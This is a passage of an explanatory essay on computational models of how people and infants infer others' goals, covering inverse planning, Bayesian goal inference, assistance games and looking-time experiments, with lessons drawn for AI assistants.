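# How people infer others' goals cheaply, and what AI assistants can borrow

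## What inferring a goal means for people and for AI assistants

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to bring about from what they do. Psychologists study it as a basic part of social life, and computer scientists study it because a machine that helps people must identify what they want. For example, suppose a man carrying a stack of magazines walks up to a cabinet and bumps into its closed doors. After perhaps three seconds, and without hearing him say a word, anyone watching understands that he wants to put the magazines inside, that he can't open the doors because his hands are full, and that somebody else could open them for him.

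Children can infer a goal before they can say much. Warneken and Tomasello (2006), in *Altruistic Helping in Human Infants and Young Chimpanzees*, acted out the cabinet scene and nine other mishaps for 24 infants aged 18 months. The infants opened the doors for the man far more often than in a control version, where he bumped into the same doors while trying to lift the magazines onto the top of the cabinet. His hands were full and the doors were closed in both versions, so a habit of opening doors for people with full hands would not explain the difference. Across the tasks, the infants took 5.2 seconds on average to help, and 84% of the helping came in the first ten seconds, before the man had looked at the child or mentioned his problem. In four of the ten tasks they helped no more than in the control version, which is hard to interpret because an infant who doesn't help may have missed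 the goal or may just not want to get up.

An observer who has grasped the goal can predict what the man will do if nobody steps in (put the magazines down and open the doors himself). She can also help him, or learn from him, for instance that this household keeps its magazines in that cabinet. Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) argue in *Planning with Theory of Mind* that psychologists have concentrated on prediction and neglected the rest, although changing what someone does takes a different kind of knowledge. In their example, Harold wants lunch from a food truck and doesn't know that it has moved from the north lot to the south lot. He uses the south door of his building only when the truck is in the south lot, so seeing him use that door is a good basis for predicting where he will go. But if his friend Grace wants him to find the truck today, sending him through the south door won't help,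 because he still thinks the truck is in the north lot and will turn round and walk there. Grace has to change his belief, say by getting him to look out of a south window.

Grace needs theory of mind for that, which is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing goals, beliefs and other mental states to others. Ho and his co-authors treat it as a causal model in which perceptions lead to beliefs, and beliefs combine with desires to produce actions. A human or AI assistant is nearly always in Grace's position, because its job is to change how things turn out for someone.

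### Goals, costs and plans

To build a machine that infers goals, or to test a theory of how people do it, researchers need a precise description of a person's situation. Most use a Markov decision process. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes its parts as the possible states of the world, the actions a person can take, a causal model of how each action changes the state, and the rewards or penalties that actions bring. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, not on what came before.

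The cabinet makes a tiny example. Let the state record where the magazines are and whether the doors are open. The man can put the magazines down, pick them up, open the doors (only with free hands), put the magazines inside (only with the doors open) or lay them on top. Suppose each action costs him one unit of effort, and the costs stop once he has what he wants. A *goal* is a state of the world that a person is trying to bring about, here "magazines inside". *Planning* means using a model of the world to work out which actions will get there at the least cost, and it is easiest to do backwards from the goal:

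- Magazines in his arms, doors open: put them inside. Remaining cost 1.
- Magazines on the floor, doors open: pick them up. Remaining cost 2.
- Magazines on the floor, doors closed: open the doors. Remaining cost 3.
- Magazines in his arms, doors closed: put them down. Remaining cost 4.

That list of instructions is a *policy*, a rule that gives the action an agent takes, or the probability of each action, in each situation. An observer can also use it to work out how much effort help would save. If the observer opens the doors while the man's arms are full, his remaining effort falls from four units to one. If he had wanted to put the magazines on top of the cabinet, the remaining effort would have been one unit whether the doors were open or closed, so opening them would have saved him nothing. The infants in Leipzig opened the doors in the case where it saved the man effort.

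In this example, every action has its intended effect. Baker and his co-authors use golf to illustrate a case where outcomes are uncertain. A player chooses a club and a shot, each shot adds one stroke to the score, and the causal model has to include the probabilities of the ball landing in various places. The mathematics can handle that, but it requires more computation.

A goal only roughly describes what someone wants. The man may want the magazines in the cabinet, but not if the noise will wake a baby, and he may prefer a neat pile to a heap. A *reward function* can express these preferences because it gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person values it. A goal is the special case in which only one state matters, apart from the effort of getting there. The difference is small in a laboratory maze but large for an assistant, since users hardly ever want one thing regardless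 of everything else.

Planning works from a goal to actions, and an observer has to work from actions back to a goal. Baker and colleagues call this inverse planning and describe it as significantly harder than planning, because several goals may fit the same behaviour and the observer may have a great many to consider. In another of their examples, a head chef who sends a cook for two raw eggs might be making a frittata or a soufflé. Suppose the restaurant sells twice as many soufflés as frittatas. Before the chef does anything, a sensible observer gives the soufflé a probability of two thirds. This is the *prior*, the probability given to a goal before seeing the evidence. The *posterior*, the probability afterwards, is still two thirds when the chef asks for eggs, because they suit both dishes equally well. If the chef then beats the whites separately, the posterior for the soufflé rises.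 Much of the skill in inferring goals is in setting the prior, because a short stretch of behaviour rarely identifies a single goal.

### The assistant as observer

An AI assistant also has to infer its user's goal, but from different evidence: a request, then the user's edits to its output, then perhaps a correction. "Make this shorter" doesn't specify what to cut. If the user puts back a deleted paragraph, the assistant learns that the user wants that paragraph, and maybe others like it, but it has to guess at the user's goal again to decide which others. Wrong guesses can now do more harm. Roy Ka-Wei Lee, in The Straits Times' *Your own personal AI agent. What could possibly go wrong?* (2026), points out that an assistant that misunderstands its user could now spend money, send an email or cancel a booking before the user notices.

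Computer scientists have two standard ways of stating the problem. The older one is inverse reinforcement learning, which means recovering a reward function from observed behaviour. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible.) Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell presented the first algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), for the case in which the observed behaviour is optimal. Arora and Doshi (2021) describe a typical use, which is to infer how a typical driver trades safety against speed from the recorded paths of cars on motorway entry ramps. The main difficulty, which Ng and Russell recognised, is that any given behaviour is optimal under many reward functions. One of these assigns zero reward to everything, which makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell therefore preferred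 reward functions that separate the observed behaviour from the alternatives as sharply as possible. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen function is the person's own.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two further faults in using inverse reinforcement learning to build a helper. The first is that a robot that watches someone get their morning coffee and adopts the reward function it infers will try to get coffee for itself instead of for the person. This is easy to fix. The second is that the method assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible doesn't teach the robot well. A person who wants the robot to learn would explain the steps and show it where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what a button does.

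Their alternative is now usually called an assistance game, a model in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows at the start. At each step both of them act, and both receive the same reward,

$$R(s, a^{H}, a^{R}; \theta)$$

where $s$ is the state, $a^{H}$ and $a^{R}$ are the actions of the human and the assistant, and $\theta$ stands for whatever the person cares about. The person can choose actions in the light of $\theta$. The assistant has only the history of what both have done so far, plus a prior over the values $\theta$ might take. Since the assistant gains only when the person does, it has a reason to find out what the person wants, and the person has a reason to teach it. Nobody has to program in either motive separately.

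Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built such a game in an environment modelled on the block-building computer game Minecraft. The person has a house in mind, and the assistant helps build it without seeing the plan. In one episode, the assistant made the walls too tall. The player broke a single block, and the assistant removed the others at that height. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this approach with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of training chatbots, in which people rate responses and the system learns to produce ones that rate well. They argue that rating single responses gives a system little incentive to stay uncertain about what a user wants, or to ask.

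### What a mind computes and how it computes it

A theory could reproduce people's guesses about goals almost perfectly and still be wrong about what goes on in their heads. The usual way to explain this comes from the vision researcher David Marr, who in 1982 distinguished three levels at which any information-processing system can be described. The computational level describes what the system computes and why, the algorithmic level describes the representations and steps it uses, and the implementational level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as neurons or silicon. A child who adds up seven eights and an adult who remembers the times table are the same at the computational level, but the child takes six steps and the adult takes one.

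Models of goal inference mostly belong to Marr's computational level. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) observe that researchers who explain the mind as a near-optimal probabilistic reasoner often cite Marr to make this point. The gap between the levels is also a practical problem. Baker and his co-authors compared inverse planning with the crude rule that a person's goal is probably whichever object they last moved towards. The two make similar predictions for many paths, so the experimenters had to include more complicated paths to tell them apart. Even a clear win for inverse planning would show only that people consider more than the last movement, not that they plan a route to every possible goal, because some other procedure might give the same answers.

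The infants' behaviour at the cabinet also has two possible explanations. They may have represented the man's goal and worked out what stood in his way, or they may have learned from many earlier scenes how such scenes usually go. Ho and colleagues distinguish this second kind of prediction from theory of mind. It takes less computation and works well until something new happens. In their example, Grace might be able to predict from her experience of Harold how he will react to an empty parking lot, but not how he will react to finding a gorilla there.

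A model can match people's answers without taking the same steps, so a good match doesn't show whether people infer goals with little computation. Reaction times and performance under distraction are better evidence, because people who are planning tend to respond slowly and a second task disrupts them. The infants' 5.2 seconds is weak evidence, since it includes both working out the goal and deciding to get up. If there are enough possible goals, no procedure that tries them all can finish in a useful time. People must then be using a method that agrees with the ideal calculation only in ordinary cases, and it becomes important to know when the two differ.

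### Three senses of "cheap"

An inference can be efficient because it needs few observations, takes little computation, or requires little prior training. An inference often has one of these properties without the others, but claims about people's efficiency often conflate them.

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, describe people as inferring goals rapidly from a few observations and a large base of background knowledge, whereas engineers often start from large data sets of expert behaviour. The background knowledge is easy to overlook. An 18-month-old who understands the man at the cabinet has watched people for a year and a half, on top of whatever evolution supplied.

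The Minecraft assistant does its heavy computation during training. It practised on many houses with a simulated person before working with a real one, and it searched through possible sequences of moves before acting, which is slow. The finished assistant doesn't need that search. When Laidlaw and colleagues switched it off, a simulated builder and the assistant completed 80.2% of the target house on average, compared with 79.8% with search. In both cases the builder needed 158 actions, compared with 200 for a builder working alone. The finished assistant can also manage with very few observations, as when it learned the right wall height from one broken block.

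Full inverse planning needs no practice and can produce an inference from a single observed step, given a list of possible goals and a prior over them. But for each new person in each new situation, it has to compute what a planner would do under every goal on the list.

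## Inverse planning, or reasoning backwards from actions to goals

In inverse planning, an observer runs a planner once for each goal the person might have, then checks which plan best matches what the person did. The full name is Bayesian inverse planning, after Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. With only two goals, you can do the calculation by hand.

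### One step to the right

Suppose a man is standing in a corridor, with a lift four paces to his right (goal A) and a staircase four paces to his left (goal B). Each pace costs him one unit of effort. He takes one pace to the right. The observer then does four things:

1. She lists the possible goals and gives each a prior. Here she thinks A and B equally likely, so each gets 0.5.
2. She plans for each goal. If the man wants the lift, a step to the right starts a path with a total cost of 4, and a step to the left starts one with a total cost of 6, because he will have to walk back again. If he wants the stairs, the step to the right costs 6 in total and the step to the left costs 4.
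3. She works out how probable the step to the right is under each plan.
4. She multiplies each probability by the prior for that goal, and divides by the sum of the results so that they add up to 1.

To do the third of these she needs a rule that turns costs into probabilities. She could assume that people always take the cheapest path, but then a single stray step would rule out the true goal for good. Most models use *softmax choice* instead, also known as Boltzmann rationality. It makes better actions exponentially more likely, but not certain:

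$$P(a \mid s, g) = \frac{e^{-\beta\, C_g(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta\, C_g(s,a')}}$$

$C_g(s,a)$ is the total cost of reaching goal $g$ by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the best plan. The sum is over every action the person could have taken. With $\beta = 1$, the man steps right with probability $e^{-4}/(e^{-4}+e^{-6})$, or about 0.88, if he wants the lift, and 0.12 if he wants the stairs.

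The fourth operation is Bayes' rule, here for a whole series of actions:

$$P(g \mid a_1,\dots,a_T) = \frac{P(g)\prod_{t} P(a_t \mid s_t, g)}{\sum_{g'} P(g')\prod_{t} P(a_t \mid s_t, g')}$$

Multiplying 0.88 and 0.12 by the priors gives 0.44 and 0.06, and dividing 0.44 by their sum gives the lift a posterior of 0.88. If the man takes a second step to the right, the posterior rises to 0.98. Each step to the right is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely from someone who wants the lift as from someone who wants the stairs, so the odds on the lift go from 1 to 7.4 and then to about 55. A step back to the left would divide the odds by 7.4.

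A strong prior can outweigh early evidence. If the observer knew that nine people in ten take the stairs, one step to the right would raise the probability that the person is heading for the lift to only 0.45, and a second step would raise it to 0.86.

The rationality parameter $\beta$ (beta) is how reliably the observer expects the person to choose the lower-cost action. At $\beta = 0$, she expects the man to be equally likely to step either way, so she learns nothing from his step. After one step to the right, she gives the lift a probability of 0.73 if $\beta = 0.5$ and 0.98 if $\beta = 2$. With a high $\beta$, she can draw strong conclusions from little evidence, but she treats stray steps as nearly impossible. At $\beta = 5$, she expects a man heading for the lift to step left about once in 22,000 times. Since $\beta$ multiplies a cost, its value depends on the units of cost, and a figure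 from one experiment means little in another.

Engineers can estimate $\beta$ from data. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) describes an assistant that shares control of a cursor with its user and updates the probability of each possible target with every movement the user makes. Its designers fitted the model to 1,968 recorded cursor paths with known targets and got a $\beta$ of 10. The assistant does hardly any planning, because it scores each movement by how far the movement departs from the direct line to each target.

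Softmax choice models every mistake as a slip, in which the person knows how good each option is but picks a worse one anyway. Someone who takes the long way round because he never thought of the short way has made a different kind of mistake, and no value of $\beta$ describes it well.

### Aliens in a maze

In 2009, Baker and colleagues tested whether people's guesses follow this calculation with three experiments at MIT. In the first, 16 people watched animations of an "alien", a small circle that left a trail as it moved across a grid 17 squares wide and nine high. Its possible goals were marked A, B and C. A wall stood in its way, sometimes with a gap it could pass through. Each of the 99 clips stopped before the alien reached its goal. Participants then chose the most likely goal and rated how likely the other two were in comparison.

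The experimenters compared three versions of inverse planning with the crude rule that goes by the last movement alone:

- The *fixed-goal* model assumes that the alien has one destination and keeps to it.
- The *changing-goal* model allows it to switch destination after any step, with a probability that the experimenters fit to the data.
- The *subgoal* model allows it to visit some other square on the way.
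- The *last-movement* rule is, mathematically, the changing-goal model with no memory, in which the goal may change at every step.

In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the longest version of each path and judged what the alien's goal had been at some earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien travel to the same place several times, often through the same intermediate square, and predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives each model's correlation with people's average ratings, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The experimenters fitted the models to part of the data and tested them on the rest, so that a model would not score highest just by having more adjustable parameters.

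| Model | Goal now | Goal earlier on the path | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last-movement rule does very well in the first column. The difference between 0.96 and 0.97 is statistically significant, but it comes from a small number of clips, nearly all with a gap in the wall. Suppose the alien walks round the wall when it could have gone through the gap. Goal B lies behind the gap, so the detour is evidence for A, even if the alien's latest step suits A and B equally well. People then rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the two were about equally likely under the last-movement rule. If the alien then turned towards B, people switched to B at once. The fixed-goal model still favoured A, because it had to fit the whole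 path to one goal.

That model also fitted people's judgments best with a $\beta$ of 0.5, compared with 2 for the changing-goal model, because it could account for a detour only by treating the alien as erratic. A low $\beta$ can therefore mean either that the person is careless or that the observer has left the person's real goal off her list, and she can't tell which from $\beta$ alone.

The third experiment separates the models much more clearly. If an alien makes a large detour through one square from several starting points, people expect it to do so again. The fixed-goal model always predicts the direct route. The two models with changing goals, which needed an extension to make predictions for new routes, predict that the alien will wander. The subgoal model tracked how people's confidence grew with each example and matched their reluctance to infer a subgoal when the detour was small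 or when a wall explained it.

So the best model depends on the task. Baker and his co-authors found that, in each experiment, the model that best matched people's judgments also gave the highest probability to the aliens' paths. They suggest that people infer the kind of goal as well as the goal itself. This explanation is sensible, but it adds another layer of inference to an already long calculation.

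### Food trucks and false beliefs

All of the maze models assume that the alien knows where everything is. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) drops that assumption. In its main example, a student leaves his office to look for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) sometimes come to campus, which has parking for two. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck would be round the corner, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene.

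To get that answer, an observer has to infer what the student wants, what he believed and what he could see, all from the same few steps. For a single action $A$ the calculation is

$$\Pr(B_0, B_1, D, V, S \mid A) \propto \Pr(A \mid B_1, D)\;\Pr(B_1 \mid V, B_0)\;\Pr(V \mid S)\;\Pr(B_0, D, S)$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last term is the prior over the student's initial belief $B_0$, his desires $D$ and the situation $S$. The situation determines what he sees, $V$, which is anything in his line of sight. He uses what he sees to update his initial belief to $B_1$. The new belief and his desires together determine how probable each action is, again by softmax choice. The student's planning problem is what computer scientists call a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, meaning that he can't see the whole state of the world. *Identifying Informative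 Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) distinguishes inverse planning from inverse reinforcement learning on the grounds that inverse planning models the thinking behind an action as well as the reward function.

In the first experiment, which used 73 scenarios, 16 people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find in the far spot. The full model's correlation with their ratings was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A simplified version in which the student always knows where the trucks are reached 0.72 for desires but about zero for beliefs. Another, in which walking takes him no effort, reached 0.75 for desires and 0.10 for beliefs.

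Baker and colleagues also tested a model that predicted ratings of desire and belief directly from motion cues, such as "he moved towards this truck", with ten adjustable weights and no model of a mind. Its correlation with people's ratings was only 0.62 for desires, but for beliefs it was 0.77, almost the same as the full model's. This weakens the experiment's evidence that people infer beliefs by inverse planning. Baker and colleagues point out that the cue-based predictions mostly fell into two tight clusters, whereas people's ratings varied more finely. The full model's high correlation for desires also needs careful interpretation, because the model predicted the differences between the seven basic types of scenario very well, but within a type its predictions for desires were almost unrelated to people's ratings.

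The second experiment is better evidence for inverse planning. It asked 176 people to work out where three food carts were, although only the student could see them. They knew that he liked Afghani food best, then Burmese, then Colombian, and that the Afghani and Burmese carts might be closed. Six possible arrangements of the carts and four combinations of open and closed gave 24 possible worlds. In one scenario, the student looks into the north hall, goes on until he can see into the west hall, and then returns to the north. Nearly everyone concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghani cart in the west, which makes sense if he found his favourite closed and went back for his second choice. The full model's correlation with people's judgements was 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the version with an all-knowing student, 0.46 for the version with a student who doesn't mind walking,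 and 0.61 for the motion-cue model, even with 48 adjustable weights. Participants could locate the carts only by reasoning about what the student saw and wanted, so a simple association between movement and answer is a much less likely explanation for their judgements.

### Sharing a burrito

In all of these studies the cost of an action is physical effort. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, September 2026) added a social cost. Suppose Alice and Bob buy one burrito from the Mexican truck. They can fetch a knife and cut it in half, or both take bites from it. Someone who sees them take bites will probably guess that they are a couple or close friends. A model that includes only hunger and walking distance can't produce that guess.

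The new model adds discomfort to effort, and makes the discomfort depend on the relationship:

$$\text{cost}(a) = \text{effort}(a) + \text{risk}(a)\,(1 - I)^{\gamma}$$

Here $\text{risk}(a)$ is how much the action exposes two people to each other, $I$ is their intimacy, from 0 for a formal relationship to 1 for the closest, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly discomfort fades as intimacy grows. The observer can run the usual calculation backwards to solve for whichever quantity she doesn't know.

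In six experiments with 1,554 participants, people read short stories about pairs like Alice and Bob and gave their opinions before and after learning what the pair did. When the pair took bites from the same burrito, people thought them more intimate, but less so if the two were very hungry or the nearest knife was far away. People who already knew that the relationship was formal inferred that the pair badly wanted the food or that there was no knife nearby. The model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with the average changes of opinion. A version without discomfort made almost the same predictions for colleagues as for couples. A version with only discomfort correctly predicted the direction of people's guesses about intimacy, but did not predict how those guesses depended on hunger and knives. The full model, with weights fitted only to the stories about food, also predicted judgements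 about other kinds of closeness, such as sharing a blanket or describing a painful breakup, with a correlation of 0.98.

Those are averages over many people and 16 stories at a time, which removes most of the noise. They are good evidence that the model includes the right factors, but they can't show that any one reader combined those factors by Bayes' rule.

### Small displays and ready-made goals

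An experimenter who marks three squares in a maze as the possible goals spares participants much of the work, because they don't have to think of the possibilities themselves. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* that models of goal inference have generally assumed a small, fixed set of goals, which leaves open how people come up with plausible ones. Zeppi and Blokpoel (2017), in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable*, quote the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's demand that a model of the mind should work in the real world and not only in "the small world of an experiment with only a few cues". A computer can do full inverse planning very quickly in a maze with three goals. The match between its results and people's judgments there may be weak evidence of how people infer goals when there are hundreds of possible goals, or hundreds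 of ways to reach each one.

Nakahashi and Yamada (2018), in *Modeling Human Inference of Others' Intentions in Complex Situations*, found a case in which people depart from full inverse planning. In their example, a robot is heading for either an orange door or a green one. To open a door, it must first assemble a key of the right colour from three parts, and there are several copies of each part lying around. The robot sets off on a path that looks like a reasonable way to collect the orange parts. But it hasn't taken the shorter path to an orange key, so full inverse planning favours the green door. Many people say orange because they haven't noticed the shorter path.

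Nakahashi and Yamada call this a plan-predictability bias: observers consider only a few plans, namely the ones that are easy to predict from what they have just seen. The full model asks how probable the observed actions are under each complete plan $p$ and adds up the results,

$$P(\mathbf{a} \mid g) \propto \sum_{p} P(\mathbf{a} \mid p)\,P(p \mid g)$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the series of actions so far. Their model replaces $P(\mathbf{a} \mid p)$ with $P(p \mid \mathbf{a})$, the probability that someone who has done $\mathbf{a}$ will go on to complete plan $p$, and calculates it from the cost of what remains to be done. Such an observer looks ahead from where the robot is now, and doesn't check whether it should have come this way at all.

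The researchers tested both models on 47 adults in Japan. In each of nine tasks, participants watched an agent collect some of the parts of an object and rated four candidates for what it was making. The full inverse planning model's predictions had a correlation of 0.765 with the average ratings, compared with 0.916 for the model with the bias. The full model also did worse when more parts remained to be collected, leaving more routes open, while the biased model did not. The researchers designed the tasks so that the two models would disagree, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how often people go wrong in everyday life. Some participants matched the full model better and apparently did notice the shorter routes.

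One answer from defenders of inverse planning is that the theory belongs to Marr's computational level, so it isn't a claim about the steps people take. Another, from Baker and colleagues' 2017 paper, is that people needn't consider every combination of beliefs and desires at once. An observer of the hungry student could first assume that he has no particular expectations, infer what he wants from his whole path, and then use that to work out what he must have believed. The appeal to Marr is legitimate when only the steps are in dispute, but the plan-predictability bias is a difference in people's answers, which a computational-level theory has to account for. However, Nakahashi and Yamada's own model still plans for each goal and applies Bayes' rule, and changes just one factor in the calculation.

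The other answer is to move from small displays to tasks with many more possible goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked 100 people to watch someone spell a word by stacking lettered blocks, and to type guesses about what it was. The word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 possibilities, depending on the blocks. If the person puts I on top of NK, "pink" is a natural guess. If they then put T on top of the P, "pink" is still a natural way to complete "ink", but someone spelling it would probably not have covered the P. In scenarios like this, people were considerably more accurate than a model that only completes words, which suggests that they rule out goals that would make the observed actions wasteful. A model that generates a few words and then checks them by inverse planning matched people's guesses slightly better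 than exact inverse planning over every possible word.

Circles in a maze also lack bodies. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*, Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) had people judge the goals and actions of someone building with blocks, and modelled the builder's arms and the effects of gravity. For example, if the builder pulls out the red block, the ones resting on it may drop into exactly the right place. Their model matched people's judgments better than rules based on distance, a planner without physics, or ChatGPT 5.0. *AutoToM* (2025) sets up the problem by itself. For each question, it proposes which mental states matter, adjusts that proposal, and then runs inverse planning on the result.

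Chen and colleagues conclude that, in general, computationally demanding reasoning is more plausible if it runs over a small set of options that a less demanding process has supplied. In their studies, a language model supplied the options. It read each story, listed what Alice and Bob might have done instead, and scored every option for reward, effort and risk.

This is the right kind of reply, but it moves much of the difficulty to proposing the options, and Chen and her co-authors take no position on how people do that. They also still chose which quantities the participants had to infer.

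### What the full calculation costs

Without such help, inverse planning is demanding in four ways for a mind or a machine.

Inverse planning requires the observer to solve a planning problem for every possible goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the total computation as proportional to $G \times B \times T$, where $G$ is the number of possible goals, $B$ is the number of units of search allowed per goal at each step, and $T$ is the number of observed steps. The total grows only linearly with the number of goals, but with 807 possible words, 100 units of search and ten observed moves, inferring one short word already takes about 800,000 units.

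People usually want several things at once, and the possible combinations multiply quickly. In Baker's third maze experiment, the alien's destination could be any of up to 136 squares, and allowing one subgoal on the way gives nearly 18,500 pairs of subgoal and destination. Someone who asks an assistant to draft an email may want it to be brief, sound friendly and avoid promising a date, among other things. Twenty such wishes, each of which the person may or may not have, make more than a million combinations.

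In *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, Blokpoel, Kwisthout and colleagues proved that finding a person's most probable set of goals is NP-hard. This means that a method whose running time grew only as a fixed power of the problem's size would also solve a huge class of other problems that fast, and nobody has found one. They proved it by showing how to rewrite any case of 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle about whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, as a problem of goal inference. Each true-or-false variable becomes a goal that the person has or lacks, and each condition becomes an observed action. The problem can be hard even with only one observed action. It becomes manageable if the person pursues only a few goals at once, or if one explanation is far more probable than the rest. The three maze models are manageable too. Three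 goals that may change at each of 13 steps produce about 1.6 million possible sequences of goals, but since each goal depends only on the one before, a program can work through them step by step without listing them.

The observer can't see what the person believes, what he plans to do or what he saw before she arrived, so she has to add up the probabilities over every possibility. Beliefs alone can take a lot of computation, because each belief is itself a set of probabilities. If she rounds these to the nearest tenth, the hungry student can have 66 different beliefs about whether the far spot holds the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. For the 24 possible worlds of the second food-truck experiment, there are over 92 million. The number of possible plans also grows quickly. If an object needs four parts and each is available in three places, there are 81 ways to collect them.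 Finding the best plan under uncertainty is intractable in general, and Baker and his colleagues used approximate solvers even for their small campus.

**People who reason about each other.** In a conversation or an assistance game, both people choose their actions partly according to how they think the other will interpret them, unlike the student looking for lunch, who pays no attention to the person watching him. Suppose Grace considers ten possible states of mind for Harold, each with ten possible views about what Grace intends. That gives her 100 cases, and another level of reasoning gives 1,000. Each case needs its own planning, because what Harold does depends on what he expects from her. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by treating Alice and Bob as a single planner with shared knowledge, which works in the burrito example but not when two people have misunderstood each other.

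## What infants assume about other people's goals

An observer can avoid much of that work by ruling out explanations in advance. If she assumes that people reach for objects rather than places, don't waste effort, and work harder for what they value more, she has far fewer possibilities to compare. Developmental psychologists look for assumptions like these in the first year of life, because a six-month-old has had little time to learn them and nobody can have explained them to her.

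### What a long look means

Infants can't follow instructions or answer questions, so most of the evidence comes from timing how long they look at something. In a typical experiment, a baby sits on a parent's lap and watches the same kind of event repeatedly. Some experimenters continue until the baby looks for only half as long as at first, which they call habituation, while others show a fixed number of trials. The baby then sees two new events, one that fits the assumption under test and one that breaks it. Each event lasts until the baby looks away for about two seconds. If babies on average look longer at the event that breaks the assumption, the experimenters conclude that the babies expected something else.

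Babies also look longer at things simply because they are new. A good experiment therefore makes the event that fits the assumption look unfamiliar, and the event that breaks it look much like what the baby has been watching. If the baby still looks longer at the event that breaks the assumption, novelty isn't the reason.

The look still has several possible explanations. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, list surprise, interest, confusion and preference, and note that infant experiments rarely distinguish between them. They also warn that a method can reveal a difference between groups of babies while revealing little about any one baby, who might respond differently next week. Because the look comes after the event, it shows only that the baby told two outcomes apart, not that the baby had predicted either of them.

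### Reaches and detours

Many researchers have adapted an experiment that the psychologist Amanda Woodward published in 1998 in *Infants selectively encode the goal object of an actor's reach*. *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (Robson and Kuhlmeier, 2016) describes the procedure. Infants of six and nine months watched a hand reach out and grasp one of two objects until they lost interest. The experimenter then swapped the objects' positions. The hand either reached to a new place for the same object or repeated its earlier movement and so grasped the other object. The infants looked longer when the hand grasped the other object, even though they had already seen that movement. They had apparently understood the original reach as directed at the first object.

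Woodward's experiment is about which object a person wants. György Gergely and colleagues had already studied how people get what they want, in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (1995). Their infants watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Once the barrier was gone, the infants looked longer when the small circle made the same jump than when it went straight across, which they had never seen it do. Infants who had earlier watched the same jumps with no barrier in the way showed no such difference. So infants expected the straight path only if the jumps they had seen earlier made sense as a way round something.

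Removing a barrier completely is a big change, and a baby might only learn that jumps go with barriers. In *Six-month-old infants expect agents to minimize the cost of their actions* (2017), Shari Liu and Elizabeth Spelke lowered the barrier instead. Chuey, Asaba and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*. Twenty infants aged six months watched an animated character jump over a tall barrier. The barrier's height varied a little, and the character always adjusted its jump to match. When a low barrier replaced the tall one, the infants looked for an average of 16.3 seconds if the character jumped as high as before, and 11.4 seconds if it jumped just high enough. Both cases included a barrier and a jump, and differed only in whether the character jumped higher than it needed to.

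Young infants have trouble with actions that have several steps. Woo (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, notes that infants of five to ten months who see someone open a box to get a toy are more likely to take the open box as the goal. An infant of that age who watched the man with the magazines might think he only wanted the cabinet doors open, even if the infant made the right assumption about effort.

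### How effort reveals value

Knowing that people avoid wasted effort helps an observer recognise a goal, but it doesn't tell her how much they want it. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2016) proposed that people work this out with what they call the *naive utility calculus*, where "naive" means that it belongs to ordinary thinking and not to economics. It has three assumptions. People choose whatever gives them the most utility. Utility is made up of two separate things, reward and cost:

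$$U(A, S) = R(S) - C(A)$$

Here $R(S)$ is how much the person values the outcome $S$, and $C(A)$ is the cost of the action $A$ that produces it. The final assumption is that this cost depends on the person and the situation. For example, climbing a flight of stairs takes more effort for someone carrying a suitcase.

It matters to separate what a person prefers from the effort of getting it because the same action can have different explanations. Someone who reaches for an apple might like apples best, or she might prefer a banana but not enough to go out and buy one. An observer who ignores effort could wrongly conclude that she prefers apples.

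Liu, Ullman and colleagues (2017), in *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions*, tested whether infants can infer how much someone values a goal from the effort they will make to reach it. In their animations, one of two other characters, target 1 or target 2, called out, and a central character started towards it and found a barrier in the way. The central character jumped a low barrier to reach target 1 but turned back from a medium one. To reach target 2, it jumped the medium barrier but turned back from a high one.

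Suppose the low, medium and high barriers cost 1, 2 and 3 units of effort, and turning back has a utility of zero. The character should jump only when the reward is greater than the cost, so its four choices give four inequalities:

- It jumps the low barrier for target 1, so $R_1 > 1$.
- It refuses the medium barrier for target 1, so $R_1 < 2$.
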